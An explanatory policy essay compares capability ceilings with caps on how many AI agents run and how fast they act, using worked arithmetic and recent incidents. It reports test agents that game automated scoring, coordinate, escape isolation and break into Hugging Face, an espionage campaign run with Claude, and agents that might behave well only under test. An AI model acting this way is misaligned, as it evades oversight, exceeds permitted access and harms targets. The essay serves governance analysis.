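# Limiting how many AI agents run and how fast they act, instead of how skilled they are

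## Two ways to limit an AI agent: by skill or by volume

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by choosing and taking a series of actions, without a person approving each step. A plain chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer. An agent handling a customer's complaint may look up the account, draft a reply, check it against company policy and send it, with a language model picking the steps along the way. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) stresses that even the number of actions depends on what the model produces at run time, so two runs of the same task can go differently.

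Developers give an agent tools for this work: database queries, web requests, a place to run code and an email account. Much of what the agent does with them stays inside the systems of the company that runs it, but sending the reply is an external action. External actions change something outside the company's systems, and include messages, payments, logins and orders.

The agent runs on a trained model, which is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Developers find those numbers through training, which is expensive. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, and it happens at every step the agent takes. Because the weights are data, many computers can run the same weights at once. Each running agent, with its own task and working memory, is called an instance, or copy.

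Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to answer claims letters. It starts one instance at nine on Monday and has a thousand running by noon, each handling a different claim. All thousand share one set of weights, so they have the same skills and very likely the same blind spots. They also share one principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, which here is the insurer. An examiner who tested the model on Sunday would have no reason to change its score on Monday afternoon, even though it is now doing a thousand times as much work.

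In July 2026, parallel instances of advanced models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation that found more than a thousand agents coordinating through a message board. The incident shows that a thousand agents can work together in practice. It doesn't show what large numbers of weak agents can do, because these models were highly capable.

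### The limit on skill

Most proposals for keeping agents safe concern how skilled the model is. A capability ceiling permits a system only if someone has shown that its skill is below a set level. This account comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general.

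Aguirre locates the gravest risk where three properties meet. The essay gives a working test for each:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots pass this test.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn new ones. The language model GPT-4 passes. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
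- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts on the tasks it does best. Here AlphaFold passes and GPT-4 fails.

Aguirre focuses on the combination because having all three together makes humans so effective and so unlike ordinary software. A system with all three could replace people wholesale and would be hard to control. A system that lacks one of them is closer to what regulators already know how to handle. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous and competent, but it can't also work in finance.

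The policy follows from this. In Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI*, making or running a system that is strong in all three would carry strict liability, which means that the companies behind it pay for the harm it does whether or not they were careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so it would fall on every company responsible for the system, and they would have to sort out the shares among themselves. Executives would face personal liability for gross negligence. A developer could escape all this through a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which the ordinary fault-based rules apply again. The main safe harbours cover systems that are "weak", "narrow" or "passive", one for each of the three properties. There are two more, for systems that use little computation and for systems whose developer can guarantee that they are safe and controllable. To claim one, the developer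 generally writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and a government agency or an accredited auditor approves it. (For the computation one, credible estimates are enough.)

The term "weak" matters most here. Aguirre defines it as roughly below human expert level at the system's intended tasks, and gives the example of a capable but limited personal assistant. Such an assistant is general and acts by itself, but it gets the lighter treatment because it is not very skilled. The insurer's claims agent could plausibly claim the same safe harbour.

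This is softer than a ceiling, because a company could still build an expert-level system that is general and autonomous if it accepted the liability and met very demanding safety requirements. Aguirre expects, and hopes, that most would decline. Even a weak agent in the safe harbour would still be regulated. Under the essay's risk tiers, a system that is strong in autonomy and generality needs registration, independent audits and a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm. Few leading models could use the safe harbour, judging by Aguirre's examples. He lists o3, an OpenAI model that was new when the essay appeared, as already strong in intelligence. The likeliest candidates today would be small models, older ones, or ones whose developers have deliberately limited their abilities.

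Limits on skill appeal to regulators because a model needs to be tested only once. If the test is sound, which is far from certain, the result holds for every copy.

### What a limit on skill leaves open

The problem is that the result holds for every copy, no matter how many the operator runs. The definition of "weak" doesn't depend on the number of copies or how fast they act.

A footnote in Aguirre's essay lists several advantages other than skill that an AI competing with human workers would have. It does not tire, it runs faster if someone adds computing power, it can be copied along with whatever it has learned, and it can communicate at machine speed. Aguirre is describing systems at the level of typical professionals or experts, but almost none of these advantages depend on that level of skill. A mediocre agent is as easy to copy as a brilliant one. The essay proposes a separate cap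 on computation per second, which bears on speed, but its safe harbour for weak systems doesn't take into account how many of them are running.

So an agent that an auditor has correctly certified as sub-expert may still run in very large numbers, without rest, and faster than people can respond. Speed deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the standard remedy for a fallible agent is to have it ask a human when in doubt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can create further agents "at machine speed and in numbers no principal could review". It adds that every new copy can send its own questions to the same responsible person, so requests for approval can arrive faster than that person can read them. Asking a human can therefore work well for one agent but fail for a thousand equally skilled ones.

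How much volume matters depends on the harm. A thousand mediocre chess players don't add up to a grandmaster, and extra copies of a weak agent may likewise add little when the harm requires a single act of great skill. Volume matters more when the harm accumulates from many ordinary acts, because the total then depends mostly on how many there are.

### The limit on volume

A volume limit is any cap on how much a principal's agents do, not how well they do it. It can take three forms. A cap on instances limits how many copies may run at once. A cap on action rate limits how many actions they may take per unit of time, and a regulator can apply it to each instance or to all of a principal's instances together. A cap on total external actions limits how many messages, payments, orders and the like the agents may send over some period, such as a day.

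One line of arithmetic ties them together:

total actions = copies × actions per hour × hours

Here "actions per hour" is the average for one copy, and "hours" is how long each copy runs. If the rate includes only external actions, the same formula gives their total.

Suppose each of the insurer's thousand instances takes 30 external actions an hour, about what a brisk clerk might manage, and runs around the clock. Together they take 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 external actions a day. A clerk working at the same pace for eight hours takes 240, so the agents do the work of 3,000 clerks. A factor of 1,000 comes from copying and a factor of 3 from running 24 hours a day instead of eight. The total depends on the number of instances, their pace and their hours, but not on their skill. If the operator pays for faster hardware that doubles the pace, the total doubles to 1.44 million.

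Skill affects how many of those actions are bad. If the agent gets 2 percent of them wrong, which might be a respectable score for a sub-expert system, it makes 14,400 mistakes a day. At five minutes each, fixing them takes 1,200 hours, or a full day's work for 150 people, not counting the time needed to find them. Halving the error rate with a better model would help exactly as much as halving the number of copies, because the number of mistakes is the number of actions multiplied by the error rate.

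The formula also shows why the three caps are not interchangeable. Limiting the insurer to ten instances cuts the daily total to 7,200, but only if each instance keeps to its old pace. Limiting each instance to 30 actions an hour doesn't stop the insurer from starting another thousand instances. A cap of 1,000 external actions a day limits the total regardless of how many instances run or how fast they act. But a thousand instances at 30 actions an hour each would take 500 actions a minute between them, so they could use up the day's allowance in two minutes, and the recipients would get all those actions in one burst.

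Copies are also hard to count. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, notes that a "single" agent today is often several instances working together, built on more than one model. The thousand claims agents might count as a thousand instances under one definition and five thousand under another. The number of external actions they take is easier to agree on, because each action leaves a trace with another party.

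### What lawmakers count at present

Legislators have mostly based numerical thresholds in AI laws on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

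This number is a trigger threshold, so exceeding it is allowed but brings extra duties. A model's training total is fixed on the day training ends, so the insurer's model has the same total at nine o'clock, with one copy running, as at noon, with a thousand. The threshold therefore doesn't account for how widely or how fast anyone runs the model.

Other jurisdictions follow the same pattern. California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. California's law, already in effect, also takes company size into account, reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. South Korea also uses 10^26 FLOP of training, among other criteria, to decide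 which advanced systems carry added duties, according to the US International Trade Administration. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU threshold with a since-revoked US executive order and a non-statutory British code, and found that none of them attached any obligation to inference.

The journalist Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the EU figure, with tens of models expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to one. A higher figure would still apply to training, so it would not limit how many copies of a model run. The European Commission has said that it could also introduce additional thresholds, but its stated aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, which would not include a cheap model running in a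 million copies.

EU law also considers scale of use. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the training threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the factors it must consider, including the model's autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to, the number of registered end-users, and its "reach". The Commission presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. In its guidance on agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

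But *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's research centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. The researchers worry about bias, a slight slant in the answers that adds up over millions of conversations. Counting people is sensible for that concern but works poorly for agents, because the insurer with its thousand copies is still one business user. Designation also places duties on the company that provides the model and does not limit how many copies the insurer may run.

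Among published proposals, the scheme of Blycha and colleagues comes closest to a volume limit. Under it, binding legal documents state how many copies an agent may create and set aggregate ceilings for the whole collection. But the organisation that deploys the agents picks those numbers, above a minimum that legislation would fix for registration, so the scheme is closer to a company's spending policy than to a speed limit. Aguirre's cap on computation per second is also related, as are proposals to restrict long sequences of autonomous actions (Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, 2025) and to put a legal ceiling on an agent's degree of "agency" (*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, 2025).

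No law in force appears to directly cap how many agents a person or company may run. This is based on a web search, not a survey of every jurisdiction, so a local or sectoral rule may well exist. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in July 2026, would make providers of consumer agents register with the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill's duties of care, audit records and powers to deregister a provider, but no cap on the number of agents. The bill would also require the platforms it covers to let registered agents in.

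## Deciding which harms a volume limit can reduce

A legislator who wanted to write such a cap would first need to know what it would prevent. The answer varies a great deal from one harm to another, so it helps to sort them into four kinds:

- Cumulative harm grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Spam and most fraud work this way, because twice as many scam messages find roughly twice as many victims.
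- Single-success harm is complete as soon as one attempt works. A burglar who tries every door in a street needs only one unlocked door.
- Speed harm happens when agents act faster than people can notice and step in.
- Skill harm takes one act that only a highly skilled agent can carry out.

These kinds of harm overlap. A break-in to a computer network, for example, may be a single-success harm if many clumsy attempts will eventually succeed, and a skill harm if they never will.

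### Attempts and successes

Suppose a principal runs a thousand copies of an agent, and each copy makes ten attempts an hour at something harmful. Together they make 1,000 × 10 × 24 = 240,000 attempts a day. A limit of ten copies allows 2,400, provided that each copy keeps its old pace. The benefit depends on the chance that any one attempt succeeds. With *p* for that chance and *n* for the number of attempts:

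expected successes = *n* × *p*

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The second formula gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is 1 minus the chance that all *n* attempts fail. One attempt fails with a chance of 1 − *p*, and all *n* fail with a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Copies | Attempts a day | Chance per attempt | Expected successes a day | Chance of at least one in a day | Average wait for the first |
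|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 240 | practically 100% | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 2,400 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 91% | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 240,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 21% | 4 days |
| 10 | 2,400 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0024 | 0.24% | 417 days |

For cumulative harm, the relevant column is expected successes. If the attempts are scam messages and one in a thousand finds a victim, the limit cuts the number of victims from 240 a day to between two and three. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because a fraudster who can send only 2,400 messages a day will choose the recipients more carefully. If the chosen recipients are five times as likely to fall for the scam, there are 12 victims a day, which is still 95 percent fewer than without the limit.

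The same limit does very little when one success is enough to cause the harm and each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. The principal still gets at least one success on nine days out of ten. To bring the daily chance down to 1 percent, a regulator would have to allow only ten attempts a day. One copy makes that many in an hour, so hardly any honest business could use agents under such a limit.

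If each attempt has a one in a million chance of working, the limit cuts the daily chance of harm from about 21 percent to 0.24 percent. A volume limit therefore helps most against single-success harm when each attempt is very unlikely to work, either because the agents are weak or because the target is well defended. This means that ordinary security work and volume limits are complements. A company that fixes its obvious flaws moves from the second row of the table to the fourth, where the limit is far more useful.

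Daily figures make the limit look more effective than it is, though. Ten copies running for a year make 876,000 attempts, and if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 58 percent. The limit only delays success, raising the average wait from four days to about fourteen months. It also applies to each principal separately, so a hundred principals who each run ten copies make 240,000 attempts a day between them.

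### Copies that fail together and copies that share what they find

The formula for the chance of at least one success applies only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others. Attempts by copies of one model aren't independent, because the copies share blind spots. Randomness in how models produce text gives the copies a little variety, but a thousand copies vary much less than a thousand people.

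Suppose one target in ten has a flaw the model can find. Each attempt against those targets has a 1 in 100 chance of success, and attempts against the rest never succeed. Averaged over all targets, the chance per attempt is still 1 in 1,000, and the expected successes are still 240 without the limit and 2.4 with it. But the chance of at least one success against a given target is now about 10 percent with either 240,000 or 2,400 attempts, because both are more than enough to find the flaw if it exists. The limit therefore does nothing to reduce single-success harm in this case. If the average chance per attempt is instead one in a million, the limit still helps, cutting the chance of at least one success from about 9 percent to 0.24 percent.

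Test results suggest that the odds of success depend heavily on the target. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a set of hacking tests by the AI security company Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the "Easy" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since the model did slightly better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones. The score of zero doesn't show that success is impossible, because a tester would need thousands of attempts to tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from no chance. A principal with a thousand copies of the model can make that many attempts.

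Copies can also depart from independence in the opposite direction, by sharing what they find, as they did in the Hugging Face intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents worked together. The three researchers, from the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records.

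OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many received impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat the automated scoring. Roughly 1,200 agents made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the scoring worked. When one agent found an opening and another confirmed it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in.

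In this setting, one agent's discovery raises the odds for every copy that hears of it. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a crucial discovery by itself. The chance that at least one agent makes it is 86 percent with 20,000 agents and 1 percent with 100, and once the discovery is public, all the others can build on it. These odds are invented, but they show why a cap on copies might do more against cooperating agents than the independence formula implies.

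Wijk and colleagues conclude that, while trying to cheat the test, the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. It is less clear that the break-in itself needed hundreds of copies. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes the main chain of events at Hugging Face to an instance of a highly capable research model that it never meant to release. That instance benefited from what other agents had posted, so nobody can say with confidence how far it would have got by itself.

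### Outrunning the people who respond

Speed harm depends on how much the agents do before someone stops them. If the thousand copies in the example go wrong and a person takes three hours to notice and shut them down, they make 30,000 attempts in that time. Ten copies would make 300. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the thousand copies succeed 30 times on average, while the ten copies have a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

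A limit can do better than this where people have to review what the agents do. Suppose a security team can investigate 200 suspicious events an hour. A thousand copies of an agent produce 10,000, so the backlog grows by 9,800 every hour. Ten copies produce 100, and the team can check them all. The team could also keep up with twenty copies, so once the agents' pace is within what reviewers can handle, slowing them further adds little.

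A campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected in September 2025 gives an idea of how fast real attackers act. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used copies of Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its summary, which is about a thousand times too high, and corrected the error a day later. The corrected rate is close to the 2.8 attempts a second made by the thousand copies in the example, although a single request is a much smaller step than an attempt at a break-in.

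People were involved at only perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude works for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could in principle supervise two dozen intrusions at once. The operators had to check Claude's results, however, because it overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work. Agents' unreliability therefore also limits how fast attackers can work, but this limit will weaken as agents improve.

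The campaign also caused single-success harm, which a volume limit would have reduced modestly. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four of the 30 targets, the chance per target was about 13 percent. Limiting the group to ten targets would have cut the expected number of break-ins from four to 1.3, but would have left a 76 percent chance of at least one, assuming the outcomes were independent. A limit might have helped more by slowing the group down. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them, and a group working at a tenth of the speed would have done much less in that time. But a state intelligence service can be patient, and a slow campaign may be harder to spot.

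The agents outpaced the people by even more at Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on a single part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They were active in those systems from 11 to 13 July, mostly over a weekend. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. A monitoring tool had already raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, but the staff on call had advised that the test didn't need to stop.

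Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner but had trouble making sense of it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company analysed with its own AI agents in hours instead of the usual days. Most of the attackers' actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on a later company account that puts the total at 17,600. In a passage that appears in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face explains that the failed actions hid the successful path from the people looking for it. The formula for successes leaves out this harm from volume.

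A limit on how fast each agent could act would have had no effect here. The roughly 700 agents took many actions elsewhere, but the 17,600 that reached Hugging Face come to only about 25 per agent over several days, fewer than an office worker takes in a morning. A cap of 1,000 external actions a day across all of OpenAI's agents would have stretched the same work over almost 18 days, so the agents would have been less than halfway through when OpenAI noticed something on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. This assumes that the cap held, but the agents had already got round the controls that OpenAI relied on to keep them off the internet, and they might well have got round a counter in the same environment.

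### What a delay is worth

A rate limit mostly delays harm, which gives people time to respond. The forwarding limits on WhatsApp, the messaging app, are a useful example. WhatsApp originally let a user forward a message to as many as 256 people or groups at once. By 2019 it had lowered the number to 20 and then to five, after rumours and political falsehoods spread through the app in Brazil and India.

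Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested forwarding limits in a simulation. They collected images from public political groups around elections in three countries: 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia. They linked groups that had members in common, then simulated a message spreading through the resulting network like a disease. Users who receive the message are "exposed", and those who pass it on are "infected". They varied how tempting the message was to share and how many groups each user could send it to.

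Lower limits slowed the spread about tenfold, and up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256. But they didn't stop it, and content that people were very keen to share still reached the whole network quickly.

Suppose a user forwards a message to five groups of 50 people, and one reader in ten forwards it again in the same way. Each sharer then creates roughly 5 × 50 × 0.1 = 25 new ones. With a limit of 256 groups, the figure would be 1,280. The message keeps spreading as long as each sharer creates more than one new sharer, so the lower limit only makes it take more steps. For the message to die out under a limit of five, fewer than one reader in 250 would have to forward it.

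The delay can still be useful. About 80 percent of the images in the sample circulated for no more than two days, so a message that spreads slowly may go stale before it reaches many people. Melo and colleagues found a period early in the spread when many users had seen a message but few had forwarded it. WhatsApp could use that time to turn off forwarding for the message or temporarily restrict the accounts behind it. These findings come from a model of public groups and don't measure how much forwarding fell after WhatsApp changed its rules.

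Most fraud by AI agents would be easier to limit than a rumour, because it doesn't rely on the victims to pass it on. If the agents send a hundredth as many messages, about a hundredth as many people receive one. The discoveries that agents shared before the Hugging Face intrusion spread more like a rumour. One post could reach hundreds of agents, and each could build on it and post again. Capping how many messages each agent may send would slow that spread, but the WhatsApp result suggests that only a very tight cap would stop it.

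### When one copy is enough

Volume limits are least effective against skill harm, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, demonstrated in a December 2026 test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports the results. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test of its type, is a simulated company network with strong security. The designers gave earlier test networks a weak path for the models to find, but put none in this one. Each model received a goal and had to work out how to reach it without human help.

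*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

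A limit on copies would not have prevented any of these break-ins. At 15.4 hours a run, ten copies complete about 15 runs a day and a single copy completes one or two. If nearly every run succeeds, a single copy is enough for an attacker. The number of copies may not matter for GPT-5.6 Sol either, since more runs might still produce no success. The two models differed in skill, so a limit on skill would have distinguished them where a limit on copies would not.

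The number of attempts matters at an intermediate stage, when a single attempt succeeds only some of the time. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, GPT-5.5 solved an easier network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10. With a 30 percent chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 83 percent after five attempts and 97 percent after ten. A limit would have to hold the attacker to one or two attempts to make much difference, and models pass through this stage quickly as each copy becomes more capable.

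The Zero Energy result overstates the danger to a real company in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The software on the network also lacked the latest security fixes. Most importantly for a volume limit, the network had automatic protection on its machines but no human or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion.

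When a target has defenders, the pace of a single copy matters again, even for an attack that takes great skill. Suppose a company's security staff leave at six on Friday evening and return at eight on Monday morning, 62 hours later. An agent that needs 15.4 hours can start after they leave and finish on Saturday morning. If a limit on its action rate makes it ten times slower, the attack takes more than six days, and the staff return before it is half done.

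## Choosing what to count: copies, actions, length of run or computation

The calculations so far used "a copy" and "an attempt" without defining them. A regulator has to define the unit before setting a limit, and companies will arrange their agents around whatever the regulator counts. Ideally, the unit would be one that an inspector could measure, that rose and fell with the harm, and that a principal couldn't shrink by reorganising the same work, but none of the candidates meets all three conditions.

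### Copies

A workable definition of a copy might be one separate working memory for which a model has produced output in the past minute. A server usually generates text for a batch of tasks at once. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) explains that the server reads the model's weights once per step for the entire batch, but each task has its own cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. This cache physically holds the task's working memory, so whoever runs the server can count the tasks in progress.

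The definition also determines how to count sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, opens with a hypothetical user who asks an agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, so the user could be said to have one agent or eighteen. The article favours grouping AI systems by shared goals, because its aim is to let the law deter them, and a penalty has to reach whatever has the goal. Goals hardly matter for a volume limit, because eighteen instances can send eighteen messages at once whether or not they want the same thing. The limit should therefore count all eighteen, plus any instances of the other models. This count can rise quickly. The article cites one model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task.

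The words "in the past minute" are there because agents pause. *Limits*, a documentation page from the software hosting company Cloudflare, gives the maximum number of agents running concurrently on one account as "tens of millions". Each agent is a small program with its own storage. It gets 30 seconds of computing time, which resets with each new request, and it can wait indefinitely for a database or a language model to respond, at almost no cost.

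Suppose a company keeps ten million such agents and each wakes once a day for 30 seconds. On average, about 3,500 are awake at any moment. A rule that counted every agent would put the company at ten million, while one that counted only active agents would put it at about 3,500. The second number is a much better measure of what the company can do in an hour. But all ten million agents could wake at once, so the regulator would need to cap the peak number of active agents rather than the average.

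Counting active copies doesn't measure how much each one does. A copy that handles a thousand claims in turn counts the same as one that handles a single claim. One remedy is to count copy-hours. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a framework for measuring how much organisations use AI, adds up the steps an agent takes without a user and the hours it is actively running. It then takes a logarithm so that a 20-hour run doesn't dominate the score. A regulator would want to drop the logarithm, since the twentieth hour of spam does as much damage as the first.

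Another remedy is to count output instead of software. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) OpenAI's systems process in a day and divides that by the number a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. The result for GPT-5 was about seven million digital workers. Splitting an agent into ten doesn't change this figure, but the figure depends on a debatable estimate of how many tokens a person processes and on records that only the provider has.

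A principal can get around a cap on copies by giving each copy more to do. One copy with a long working memory can handle ten claims at once. The principal can also use faster service. In early 2026 Anthropic began offering a mode in which one of its models writes 2.5 times as fast, so ten copies could do the writing of 25. Copies are also hard to count because the provider sees separate requests, not agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to group requests from customers' software into sessions.

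Counting copies also leaves out what each copy has permission to do. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission for defining agentic AI as a group of coordinated agents. It argues that a single model that works in a loop, can run code and can write to a live database is highly agentic, while a large group of models that only pass messages to one another may have little effect on the world.

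### External actions

Counting what agents do tracks harm more closely than counting copies. External actions are the natural ones to count, because internal steps depend on how a programmer built the agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* divides a run into model calls, tool uses and handovers to other agents. One version of the insurer's claims agent might look up the customer and the policy in two steps, and another might do both in one, but the customer would get the same letter. If a regulator capped internal steps, programmers would merge them, and nothing would change outside the company.

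Each external action leaves a trace with another party, and the operator can also keep its own record. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) proposes passing every action an agent attempts through a software checkpoint, which can allow, block or alter the action, or turn it into a request for human approval. Its examples of high-impact actions are sending an email, making a payment, deleting something and granting access. Such a checkpoint could also count actions, but the other party's record is more trustworthy because a dishonest operator could falsify its own count.

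Counting all tool use would give a much larger number than counting only external actions. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool uses by agents built on its models. Nearly half were for software engineering, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of external actions could be higher, because Claude did the classifying and some external actions can be reversed. A cap on all tool use would mainly restrict programmers whose agents edit files. Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades its models order are real or simulated, which suggests that a model's provider would struggle to count external actions.

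The main weakness of counting actions is that one action can have the effect of thousands. An agent can send one email to a list of 10,000 people, or upload one file that contains a month's payroll. It can also write an ordinary program that sends the emails without further involvement from the model. WhatsApp's forwarding limit has this flaw, since it counts a whole group as a single recipient.

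An external action is better defined as one attempt to change one thing, or reach one recipient, outside the operator's systems, whether the agent acts directly or through software it started. An email to 10,000 people then counts as 10,000 actions. The definition includes failed attempts because, although a failed login changes nothing, repeated attempts drive the kind of harm that needs only one success.

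Some problems remain. Nobody knows in advance how many people will read a public post. A payment of $5 counts the same as one of $5 million, so payments need a second limit, on value. An agent that only reads web pages takes no external actions by this definition, although attackers look for weaknesses by reading. A regulator could also count page requests, but then an agent comparing hotel prices would have a higher count than one emptying bank accounts.

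### Length of run

A limit on length of run caps how many minutes or steps an agent may work before a person intervenes. Minutes are easy to measure, and Anthropic has measured them for Claude Code, its programming agent. In early 2026, the median stretch of work between starting and stopping lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a faster model finishes sooner and sub-agents do more of the work in parallel. A company facing a 30-minute limit could therefore fit more work into each run.

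Counting steps avoids this. Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research sets out the most developed version in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, which is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer lists every action the agent may take by itself and leaves out any that could be catastrophic alone, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
2. The developer decides which actions count towards the limit. Osogami suggests counting those with tangible effects, such as calls to other services or dealings with people, and ignoring the generation of single tokens.
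3. The developer gives a regulator evidence about shorter runs. If runs of *T* − 1 actions have a very low risk of catastrophe from any normal starting point, they are "strongly acceptable".
4. Runs of *T* actions then qualify as "acceptable", meaning low risk, and the agent may take up to *T* actions in a row. To go further, it consults a person and continues under careful supervision.
5. If runs of *T* actions go well for long enough, they become strongly acceptable too, and the limit can rise to *T* + 1.

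Some simple mathematics supports the fourth step. Suppose an unknown function *g* gives every run a danger score, and a run is acceptable if its score is zero or less. Let *d* be the distance between two runs, and assume that their scores never differ by more than that distance:

|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose run *x* scores −1 or lower, so it is safe with some margin. Any run *y* at a distance of 1 from *x* scores at most −1 + 1 = 0, so it is acceptable. Osogami suggests using the difference in length as the distance. A run of *T* actions is then at a distance of 1 from a run of *T* − 1 actions, and the rule follows.

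### Testing the induction

Taken literally, the assumption about *g* is too strong. Two runs of the same length are at a distance of zero, so they must have the same danger score, which would make ten web searches exactly as dangerous as ten steps of a bank fraud. The argument can still work if *g* is the score of the most dangerous run of a given length. The assumption is then that one more action never makes the worst case much worse.

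That is often false for short runs. Suppose an agent needs four actions to rob a bank account: log in, add a payee, confirm the payee and send the money. No run of three actions moves any money, but the fourth action empties the account. Osogami's proposal addresses this by also assuming that a strongly acceptable run leaves the world in a strongly acceptable state. An open session with a thief as an approved payee is not such a state. But someone would have to inspect the account to notice, and the original reason for counting actions was that nobody can reliably observe the state of an open-ended environment.

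The objection is weaker for the runs that worry Osogami most, which last thousands or millions of actions. The 5,001st action will seldom be the one that matters, though it could be if the agent has used the first 5,000 to prepare for it.

The regulator needs new evidence before every increase because each step uses up the safety margin. If runs of *T* − 1 actions score −1, runs of *T* could score 0 and runs of *T* + 1 could score 1, which is unacceptable. Proving one step safe therefore doesn't prove all the rest safe, as it would in a mathematical induction. Osogami intends the process to be slow for this reason.

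Evidence that an agent's runs are safe is hard to get. With 20 permitted actions, there are 20^10, or about ten trillion, possible runs of ten actions, so nobody can test them all. A regulator could test a sample, but would need about three million runs without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one run in a million ends in one. Even that rate is far too high if the disaster is human extinction. Osogami also warns that agents may recognise a test or behave harmlessly until a set date, in which case three million runs without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety.

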